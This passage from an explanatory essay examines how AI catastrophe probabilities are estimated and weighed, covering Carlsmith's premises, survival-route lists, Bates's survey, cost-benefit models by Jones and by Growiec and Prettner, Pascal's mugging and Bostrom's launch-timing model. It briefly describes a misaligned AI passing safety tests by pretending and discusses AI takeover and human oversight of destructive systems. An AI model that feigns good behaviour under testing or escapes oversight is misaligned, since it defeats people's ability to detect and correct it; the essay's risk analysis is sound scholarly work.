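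He found the third premise the hardest to judge. Developers train AI by selecting for good behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the goals that produce it, so a system might behave well in training but have goals nobody wanted. But he expected ordinary testing to expose many such systems, and thought companies afraid of lawsuits and regulators would hesitate to release one they had doubts about. A system could pass the tests by pretending, but only if it cared about being released and nobody noticed the pretence.

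He gave the fourth premise 65% because, if the first three hold, he expected less careful developers to release dangerous systems anyway, and others to follow for fear of falling behind. He didn't go higher mainly because smaller accidents would probably come first and give people a chance to react. On the fifth premise, a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from the end of human control, but a world that had already failed to prevent that much damage would be in serious trouble. He gave the sixth premise, which he had thought about least, 95%, leaving 5% for the possibility that the AI systems would go on to create a good future.

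The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the six figures in the report unchanged. Raising the first five premises by just five or ten points each, to 75%, 90%, 50%, 70% and 50%, more than doubles the product, to 11%. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

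### Listing the ways to survive

A chain of steps covers only the catastrophes that follow those steps. Carlsmith points out that somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, and that a system lacking one of the three properties might still seek power. His 5% is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

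Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four ways:

- Scientific obstacles stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI (a technical plateau).
- Humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau).
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity (alignment).
- Some of it does have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable those systems (oversight).

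Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The three philosophers therefore multiply the four chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier routes have already failed. They work this out for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
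| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ by only a factor of nine on each route. Small disagreements compound when many numbers are multiplied, so two people with fairly similar views of each step can reach very different estimates.

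Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures and conclude that the risk is at least 5%. They argue that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of saving us still faces a 20% chance that neither will. To get the risk under 5%, that person must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would then work. Cappelen and colleagues consider this quite a strong commitment, but a moderate optimist could come very close to it. Giving alignment a 50% chance, and oversight a 50% chance if alignment fails, adds up to 75% and puts the risk at exactly 5%.

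Besides extinction, they also count a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a world in which AI is so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count a world where AI merely holds political control. They look a few thousand years ahead, rather than to 2070, which is one reason they doubt that oversight will succeed. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 4% over the 44 years to 2070, but to 63% over a thousand years.

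Listing the ways humanity could survive can also give a low number. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. One critic of the book gives a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents and a 70% chance that present training methods would make them safe enough. If those methods fail, the critic puts the chance that better ones would work at 70%. If those fail too, the critic gives a 60% chance that a near miss would lead people to shut the systems down and, if they don't, a 20% chance that the AI couldn't kill or disempower everyone. Multiplying the chances of failure, 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, gives a 2.6% risk that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The critic adds roughly 8% for AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways.

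The critic's estimate is low mainly because the critic is optimistic about training. Yudkowsky and Soares give present methods almost no chance of producing a safe superintelligence, and using their view in the critic's calculation raises the estimate from 2.6% to 8.6%. If better methods had no chance either, the estimate would be 29%.

### Why the two lists err in opposite directions

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, explains that the estimate depends on whether one lists steps to catastrophe or ways to survive. Either list will probably be incomplete, so the estimate tends to be too low when routes to catastrophe are missing and too high when ways to survive are missing.

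Dung's example of a missing route is a world with many superhuman AI systems, none of which shares our goals. Nobody oversees them, but the others would stop any one of them from taking over, which protects people for the same reason that no single human has destroyed humanity. If the moderate optimist in the table gave this a 30% chance of saving us after everything else had failed, the risk would fall from 6.25% to 4.4%, below the 5% that Cappelen and colleagues defend. Adding a line for "anything else" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can judge the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

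In a reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, and are willing to add a fifth route. But they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or trouble with the babysitter. He could stay away for some other reason, but that would be surprising. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because we know why people miss parties from having seen it happen many times, while nobody has yet seen whether a civilisation survives the arrival of extremely powerful AI.

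The choice of list can also change how a person's doubts affect their estimate. People debating AI risk usually start by assuming that humanity will survive and ask what might destroy it. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observes that the survival approach reverses this, starting from the assumption that humanity will be destroyed and asking what might prevent it. A person who finds every story about the future speculative will get a low risk from the first approach, because they doubt each step to doom, and a high risk from the second, because they doubt each way to survive.

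Dung recommends making both lists and treating the results as the bottom and top of a range. If the bottom is higher than the top, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This check is useful only if both lists describe the same event by the same deadline, which Carlsmith's and Cappelen's don't. The results are also bounds only if the probabilities on each list are right, so the critic's 2.6% is not an upper bound for anyone who thinks 70% is too generous for present training methods.

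### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky has a more basic objection, which is that people can make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages and giving each a reasonable-sounding probability. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose a woman wants to know whether her neighbour will get to work on Monday. She lists eight things that have to go right, from his alarm clock to the lift at his office, and gives each a 90% chance. The product is 43%, even though he gets to work nearly every Monday. A 90% chance is far too low for an alarm clock, but people are reluctant to write 99.8%, so each extra stage can push the answer further below the true probability.

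People also find it hard to estimate the probability of each stage as if the earlier ones had already happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail. Each fails with 90% probability if control is hard and 10% if it is easy. Taken separately, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the probability that all three fail is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%.

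The difference comes from what she would learn as each safeguard failed. If the first failed, she would have good reason to think that control is hard, and should put the chance of the second failing at 82%. If that failed too, she should put the chance of the third failing at 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives 36.5% again. Someone who writes down 50% three times overlooks that one safeguard's failure is evidence that the others are more likely to fail. This mistake lowers the estimated risk whether the argument lists steps to doom or ways to survive, because in both cases catastrophe requires several things to go wrong together.

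Carlsmith accepts that both problems may affect his figures, but he replies that guessing the final number directly can err in the opposite direction, by hiding how many separate things have to happen. Finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and some events do depend on many conditions. As a check, he rewrote his argument with only three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 5% again. He also reworded it as a list of reasons why things would turn out fine, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He didn't think these checks proved much, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

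A small survey is a slightly better test. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, Alex Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for their probabilities on six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises. He also asked them directly how likely an out-of-control AGI was to cause a catastrophe if someone built one. The direct answers averaged 23.2%, while multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Multiplying the steps gave lower numbers, consistent with Yudkowsky's objection, but not dramatically lower. However, the respondents answered both kinds of question in one sitting, and some may have tried to keep their answers consistent.

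### Uncertainty about the inputs

Bates mainly wanted to know what happens when people are very unsure about each step. His respondents disagreed widely, and he treated their disagreement as a measure of the community's uncertainty. He borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why we see no signs of alien civilisations. He picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, then multiplied the six answers to get the risk in one simulated world. He did this 5,000 times.

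When the steps are multiplied, a low answer reduces the risk more than a high answer raises it. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%. If one of them drops to 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, but if one rises to 100%, it only reaches 7.8%. A single low answer is enough to make a simulated world fairly safe, and just over half of the worlds had a risk below 3%. About 5% had a risk of 50% or more. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%, the geometric mean of all the results.

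Nearly all of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average, not from taking uncertainty into account. Bates picked the answers for the different steps independently, and the arithmetic mean of a product of independent numbers equals the product of their means. So the arithmetic mean of his simulated risks should be close to 18.7%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* itself puts it at perhaps 15%. The simulation is useful for showing how the risk might be spread between safe and dangerous worlds, but it gives no reason to think that the overall risk is lower.

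Bates also acknowledges that his method is very sensitive to how the answers to different steps are related. Someone who thinks alignment is hard probably also thinks a misaligned AI would be hard to contain. Picking the two answers from different people ignores that relationship. The forecaster made the same mistake when she wrote down 50% three times.

### Which average a decision needs

Someone who gives equal credence to a risk of 20% and a risk of 0.1% can average them in two ways. The arithmetic mean is (20% + 0.1%) / 2, or about 10%. The geometric mean is the square root of 0.2 × 0.001, or about 1.4%. (The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.6%.)

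The driver deciding whether to pay $4 for parking or risk a $60 fine may not know how often wardens patrol the street. Suppose her chance of a fine is 20% if they patrol heavily and 0.1% if they hardly patrol at all, and she considers the two equally likely. Using the geometric mean of these chances, she would expect to lose 85 cents by not paying, so she would risk the fine. But if a thousand drivers in her position didn't pay, half of them on heavily patrolled streets, about 100 would be fined on those streets and almost none on the others. Their fines would total about $6,000, compared with $4,000 for parking. The expected cost of not paying is $6.03 per driver, so she should pay for parking.

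Calculating an expected value therefore requires the arithmetic mean, whether the estimates come from several people or are one person's competing guesses. Someone who thinks the risk of AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% has a p(doom) of about 10%, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that the risk is 20%.

The geometric mean describes the middle of a set of numbers in terms of ratios. In the example, 1.4% is fourteen times the lower risk and a fourteenth of the higher one, so it is a reasonable summary of the order of magnitude people have in mind. If several forecasters estimate the same probability, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean of their odds may also be a better guess than the arithmetic mean. But Bates presents his simulated risks as worlds we might be living in, and the arithmetic mean is the right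 one for a decision that has to account for all of those worlds at once.

Bates cared more about the spread than about either average, and the driver's case shows why. If a resident could tell her how often the wardens come, she would pay on a patrolled street but not on a quiet one. Her average cost would drop from $4 to about $2.03, so the information is worth almost $2 to her. Bates argues that funders should likewise spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. He suggests starting with whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. On average, his respondents gave such an AI a 57% chance of disempowering nearly everyone, while the self-described experts gave it 76%. This step accounted for most of the difference between the experts' overall estimate and everyone else's.

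## The view that even a small probability calls for strong caution

Someone can think that AI will probably turn out fine and still want governments to treat it as an emergency. On this view, a 1% chance of extinction is already far more than anyone should accept, so people can agree on strong caution even if one of them says 1% and another says 20%. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

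1. An AI catastrophe would be an enormous loss, and nobody could undo it.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. Precautions would cost far less than the expected loss.
4. Therefore, people should take the precautions.

A 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of about 80 million lives, counting only people alive today. The burden of almost any precaution seems small compared with that loss.

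The third premise needs a correction, however. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a 1 in 300 chance of burning down this year, so the expected loss is $1,000. A $50 smoke alarm that removes a quarter of the risk saves $250 on average, and the owner should buy it. A night watchman who charges $900 and removes half of the risk saves only $500. He costs less than the expected loss, but he is still a bad buy. A precaution is worth taking if

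(reduction in the probability) × (size of the loss) > (cost of the precaution).

Extinction would be so great a loss that even a very small reduction in its risk can be enough to justify a precaution. But advocates of the precaution still have to argue that it reduces the risk at all.

The loss would be irreversible as well as large, and both matter. People have made most technologies safer by studying accidents, but nobody would be around to study this one. Holding back also usually leaves a society able to change its mind later, which it couldn't do after going ahead and losing everything.

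### Spending more, slowing down and not building

"Strong caution" can mean spending much more on safety while AI development continues, slowing development down, or not building the most powerful systems at all. People often move between these as if the same argument supported them all, but their drawbacks are very different. Safety research costs money. Slowing down delays whatever good AI would do and may let a less careful competitor get ahead. Not building the most powerful systems gives up their benefits for as long as the ban lasts.

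In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks only how much society should spend to make it less dangerous. The answer could be a huge sum and still not give anyone a reason to stop developing AI.

Economists also disagree about whether danger is a reason to go slowly. Jones cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that delaying the adoption of a powerful technology can be best if the harm it might do is irreversible. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend what safety requires. If so, faster growth could be safer because it would shorten the dangerous period.

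### What a 1% risk is worth in dollars

American agencies that write safety rules value a life at around $10 million. Economists call this amount, which a government will spend to prevent one expected death, the value of a statistical life. An agency using it would approve a measure that costs $1,000 per person and spares each person a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying.

At the same rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person in the United States, about $85,000. But the payment protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, and people can spread it over several years. If the danger falls within the next twenty years, $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, which is between 5% and 6% of GDP per person (Jones puts it at 5%).

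This calculation gives no weight to future generations. Philosophers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued for preventing extinction partly because trillions of people might live in the future. Jones argues, as Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have, that governments could justify spending large sums on prevention by the methods they already use for road safety and air pollution.

The $10 million figure is an uncertain guide here for two reasons. It is meant for small risks, and someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death might be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance. Using it also treats extinction as many separate deaths. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suggest that humanity should be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own deaths, because after an ordinary death other people carry on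 and have children. Adjusting for the first problem would lower the $100,000, and adjusting for the second would raise it.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. As people stayed at home and businesses closed, the country lost nearly 4% of its GDP. If reducing a 0.3% risk was worth 4% of GDP, reducing a 1% risk from AI would seem to be worth at least as much. Jones treats the comparison cautiously, because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. People in 2020 could also see the deaths and had a fairly good idea that staying apart would prevent some of them, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about what spending on AI safety would achieve.

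### Jones's full model

The $100,000 is what it would be worth paying to eliminate the whole risk. To allow for spending that removes only part of it, Jones builds a model in which people choose what share of their income to spend on safety over ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. Without any spending, the risk is 1%. He assumes that half of this risk would remain no matter how much people spent. The other half shrinks as they spend more, and spending an entire year's GDP would cut that half by 50%. Nobody has measured how well such spending works, so Jones chose plausible starting figures and then varied them.

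In the baseline case, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Recommended spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
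| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| People also value one future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the runs, the optimal amount was zero because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13%.

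These recommendations seem much too high by Jones's own standards. In the baseline case, he values removing all of the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, so people would pay about four times what the added safety is worth to them. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the model, which compares spending over a ten-year period with a value of life counted in single years. This makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. When both are counted in years, the same formula gives zero spending in the baseline case and a positive amount only when the risk reaches about 2.4%.

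The $100,000 calculation doesn't have this problem. The correction shows how much the result depends on the assumed effectiveness of spending, not that safety spending is wasteful. The baseline assumption is rather pessimistic. If spending a full year of US GDP, roughly $29 trillion, removes only half of the removable risk, the first $290 billion removes less than 1% of it. There may well be cheap, useful safety research projects that nobody has funded yet, in which case the first few billion dollars would reduce the risk far more per dollar. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $8,500. At $10 million per life, that is worth paying if it lowers the risk from 1% to just under 0.92%.

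### When a planner should refuse to build

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask whether anyone should build transformative AI, meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing for humanity. Without such AI, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no danger. With it, AI takes over the important decisions, and either it has the wrong goals and everyone dies at once, or consumption grows by 30% a year forever.

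The planner adds up human wellbeing over all future years, giving less weight to later ones, and counts extinction as zero. She is indifferent between the two options when

(1 − extinction risk) × (wellbeing with AI, if all goes well) = (wellbeing without AI).

In the baseline case, Growiec and Prettner find that she should build the AI only if the extinction risk is below 0.28%. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is higher, at 0.38%, and that estimate is not conditional on anyone building such AI.

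The threshold is so low mainly because of how the model values wealth. A number for risk aversion sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With the baseline value of 1.5, the wellbeing from consuming C in a year is

2 − 2/√C,

where C is a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive. Wellbeing can never rise above 2, however rich people become. The published thresholds imply that consumption starts at about 47,000 times the minimum, which gives a wellbeing of 1.99. People are therefore already within half a percent of the best life that money could ever buy. The planner would be risking everything for an improvement she could barely notice, and she refuses unless the risk is tiny.

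The table shows how changing one baseline assumption affects the threshold. The discount rate, 3% a year in the baseline, is the rate at which the planner reduces the weight of later years.

| Assumption changed | Highest extinction risk the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.28% |
| Risk aversion of 0.7 | any risk short of certainty |
| Risk aversion of 1 | 45% |
| Risk aversion of 2 | 0.001% |
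| Discount rate of 0.2% | 0.08% |
| Discount rate of 5% | 0.28% |
| Growth with AI of 5% | 0.11% |
| Growth with AI of 40% | 0.30% |

Faster growth and different discount rates matter far less than risk aversion. If risk aversion is 1 or less, wellbeing has no ceiling, so 30% growth eventually makes people enormously better off and the planner will accept a large risk to get it. In the baseline, wellbeing has a ceiling, and a very patient planner accepts less risk because slower growth also gets close to that ceiling eventually, so AI's advantage is only temporary.

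Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most studies of individual behavior, such as how people spread their spending over time, find values above 1. They acknowledge that the same number may not describe how willing humanity should be to risk extinction, and they recommend treating their results with caution.

The survival minimum matters almost as much, although the paper doesn't vary it. A starting point of 47,000 times the minimum corresponds to an American who consumes $47,000 a year and could survive on $1 a year. If the minimum were $1,000 a year and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would be about 9%. A planner who believed the tournament experts' 3% would refuse to build if the minimum were $1 but go ahead if it were $1,000.

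The planner also can't choose anything in between, such as somewhat faster growth with people still in charge, or waiting thirty years to build the AI when it is safer. The 0.28% is therefore a limit on accepting an AI takeover now rather than never, which makes it a poor guide to whether a company should train its next model.

Growiec and Prettner also estimate how much the planner would pay to remove the danger if nobody could stop AI development. Even with a risk aversion of 1, she would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at 30% growth consumption would return to its original level in about seven years. The estimate also assumes that paying would certainly remove the risk, a guarantee nobody offers. Unlike Jones, Growiec and Prettner don't model how much safety the money would buy.

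### Rules that need no exact probability

Some people who favour caution don't trust the probabilities enough to calculate with them. They can appeal to the precautionary principle instead. Governments adopted a fairly mild version of it in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A government could apply the same rule to AI without accepting anybody's p(doom), but it would still have to decide which measures are cost-effective.

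A stronger version puts the burden of proof on a technology's developers. If the technology might cause a catastrophe, nobody may use it until they have shown that it won't. A related rule from decision theory, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under maximin, if building superintelligence might kill everyone and leaving it unbuilt would at worst mean slower progress, people should leave it unbuilt, whether the chance of extinction is 50% or one in a billion.

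The usual objection, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pressed against strong forms of the precautionary principle, is that doing nothing also carries risks. For a woman deciding whether to fly to her sister's wedding, the worst outcome of flying is dying in a crash, and the worst outcome of staying at home is dying in a gas explosion. Maximin seems to favor staying at home only if she ignores the risk of an explosion. Once she includes it, both worst outcomes are death, and maximin gives her no answer. The burden-of-proof rule is worse, because it forbids both flying and staying at home.

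The same thing happens with AI when we consider that a world without it could also end. An engineered pandemic might kill everyone when advanced AI might have designed a vaccine. Growiec and Prettner accept that AI could reduce such dangers, but note that it could equally help someone create a deadly pathogen. They also argue that the other dangers are much smaller. They think humanity might expect to last hundreds of thousands of years if it faced only natural risks, a tenth or a hundredth as long with nuclear and biological weapons, and perhaps only decades with unsafe AI. This argument is reasonable if those figures are roughly right, but it relies on comparing probabilities, which the precautionary rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

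The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended a narrower rule, using conditions that John Rawls set out for maximin. Under this rule, people should focus on the worst case only when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could end up with something unacceptable if they chose another option. Gardiner also limits the rule to realistic outcomes. Human extinction caused by AI clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes. It is much less clear that people care little about the possible gains, since someone with a fatal illness might care about them a great deal. Calling an outcome realistic also requires a rough judgement of its probability, precise enough to distinguish 3% from one in a billion, though not necessarily 3% from 20%.

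### Pascal's mugging

Critics sometimes dismiss the whole argument as a case of Pascal's mugging, a problem that Yudkowsky named in 2007. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells it as a story in which an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The mugger promises to come back the next day and use magic to give him extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance that the man can and will do this is one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because he expects to gain 100 happy days on average and lose only one.

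In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", the mugger names the prize after hearing the probability Pascal gives, so however small that probability is, he can promise enough to outweigh it. The problem comes from Pascal's view that a thousand times as many happy days is always a thousand times as good, not from infinity, since Bostrom makes the prize finite. If tiny probabilities of vast stakes can decide everything in this way, anyone with a frightening enough story about AI could demand any sacrifice.

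Philosophers call a person "fanatical" if she would give up a guaranteed modest good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. Harris's *Summary* gives the example of a donor with £1,500. She can buy mosquito nets that will very probably save a life, or fund a project to simulate brains in computers, which is probably physically impossible but would let valuable lives continue indefinitely if it worked. If the possible benefit is large enough, funding the brain project has the higher expected value.

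It is hard to find a good rule for avoiding this. Suppose someone is certain to receive a prize and is offered ten times as much in return for a 1% cut in her chance of getting it, from 100% to 99%. That seems a good trade. She then gets the same offer, from 99% to about 98%, and so on. After 2,000 such trades, her chance of winning anything is about two in a billion. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be reckless (accepting this result), timid (refusing one of the trades even though the gain is enormous and the added risk tiny) or inconsistent (saying that every trade improved her position but that she ended up worse off).

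Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), recommends treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. This lets us ignore Pascal's mugger, but with a cut-off of, say, one in a million, a tiny difference in probability can decide whether a danger counts in full or not at all. The result also depends on how people describe the danger. Someone could divide a 1% risk into 20,000 separate scenarios, each with a chance of one in two million, ignore them one by one, and conclude that there was no risk.

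Another solution is to put a ceiling on how good an outcome can be, so that the mugger eventually can't offer anything better. But if the ceiling applies to all the value there has ever been, then what the donor should do today depends on how close the world already is to it, and therefore on how happy people were in ancient Egypt. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues from problems like these that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. Other philosophers have attacked the argument about Egypt, and Wilkinson replies to them in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, but the debate is still open.

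### Where the charge applies to AI

Nobody has to settle that debate to deal with a 1% risk to people alive now. That risk is a hundred times the 1 in 10,000 chance in the safety-rule example, and no sensible cut-off would round it down to zero. The stakes are also fixed at about 8 billion people, so nobody can inflate them to win an argument. The amount worth paying falls in proportion to the estimated risk, from $100,000 a person at 1% to a ten-millionth of a cent at one in 10 quadrillion.

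In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner who chooses to build AI looks more fanatical than one who refuses. The planner is most cautious when wellbeing has a ceiling, and assuming a ceiling is a standard way to resist Pascal's mugger. When wellbeing has no ceiling and her risk aversion is 0.7, she accepts a 99.9% chance of extinction for a small chance of boundless wealth.

The charge starts to apply when the chance of making a difference is tiny and the argument relies on vast numbers of future people to compensate. Suppose a donor gives $1,000 and thereby lowers the risk of extinction by one in a quadrillion. Counting only people alive today, she prevents 0.000008 expected deaths. At $10 million each, this is worth $80, so the donation isn't worth making. If she also counts 100 trillion future people, she saves 0.1 expected lives, worth $1 million, and the donation is easily worth making.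 But she can't tell a reduction of one in a quadrillion from one a thousand times smaller, or from a slight increase. Someone could therefore persuade her to do nearly anything by claiming that the future population will be larger.

In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub uses a version of Pascal's mugging to ask a descendant of Pascal for a pint of beer. He argues, plausibly, that humanity's future could be very large and that any everyday action has some infinitesimal chance of affecting it. One reply is that keeping the money has an equally infinitesimal chance of saving the world, so the two chances cancel out. They need not cancel out for a 1% risk from AI, because people can have reasons to think that a particular safety measure helps more than it harms.

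Work to reduce a risk isn't a Pascal's mugging just because each person's contribution is small. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such work to voting, which most people think is sensible although one vote is very unlikely to decide an election. If a million donors together lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, each lowers it by one in a billion on average, which equals eight expected lives saved among people alive today. The mugging objection is much stronger against a project that would have only a tiny chance of helping even if everyone contributed.

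### Whether "non-zero" is enough

The size of the probability matters even when the possible loss is extinction. People who defend caution sometimes say only that the risk isn't zero, but that isn't enough to justify caution, because any action has some chance of causing a disaster and some chance of preventing one.

Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% is among the lowest given. At exactly 0.01%, removing the risk would be worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion in total. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has surely grown since then, but someone who accepted LeCun's figure could still support far more, provided it reduced the risk. At one in a billion, removing the risk would be worth one cent per person, or $3.4 million in total, which is too little to justify a large programme.

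The risk must be much larger to justify slowing down or not building AI than to justify research, because people would give up more. How much larger depends on the benefits they would lose, and the 0.28% threshold leaves out longer life, one of the main benefits AI might offer. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

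## The view that a high probability can be worth accepting

About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine changes a great deal, so a world without advanced AI is not safe. If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, someone might accept quite a high risk of an AI catastrophe for a chance at a long life.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom works through this argument in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. A patient with advanced heart disease who refuses a bypass might live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that accumulates. The operation could kill him, but if it works he gains many healthier years. To decide, he has to compare his prospects with and without the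 operation.

Bostrom takes a person-affecting standpoint, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal standpoint, which also counts people who might live in later centuries, for future work. His p(doom) is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone.

### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom estimates that the average person has roughly 40 years left, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that if a launch succeeds, medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. Someone who kept that risk forever would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

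If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, it raises average remaining life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97.1%. At a 97% risk, people would have 42 years left on average, slightly more than the 40 they have now, even though everyone would almost certainly die at once.

The break-even risk is lower if AI can do less for us. If AI adds only 20 years to the 40 we would otherwise have, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If those 60 years are also twice as good as life today, it rises to 66.7%.

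Bostrom has said that 97% is the level below which launching raises life expectancy under these assumptions, not a risk he considers acceptable. The calculation compares launching now with never launching, so it leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people keep dying of other causes. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it to 18%, which saves two people in every hundred from a failed launch. But about 2.5 in every hundred die of other causes that year, and four-fifths of them, or two in every hundred, would have survived if the launch had happened immediately. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months.

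If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting saves about five people in a hundred and costs only 1.25 their chance of a long life. The best delay is then 9.4 years. In general, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. For a fall of 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%. A higher starting risk means a longer wait, but the risk at launch is the same.

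The assumptions that gave a break-even risk of 97% therefore favour waiting until the risk is below 19%, if safety research progresses at this rate. Launching immediately at a 50% risk gives people an average of 700 more years, and waiting 9.4 years gives them about 910. Quoting the 97% as Bostrom's advice leaves out most of his paper, including this result.

Very fast and very slow safety progress both shorten the best delay. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, the best delay is 3.9 years. If it falls by only 1% a year, the first year of waiting saves 0.5 people in every hundred but loses 1.25, so the best choice is to launch immediately, despite a 50% chance of killing everyone. This result depends heavily on the person-affecting standpoint. Waiting a century would make AI much safer, but almost nobody alive today would benefit.

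### Discounting, better lives and caution

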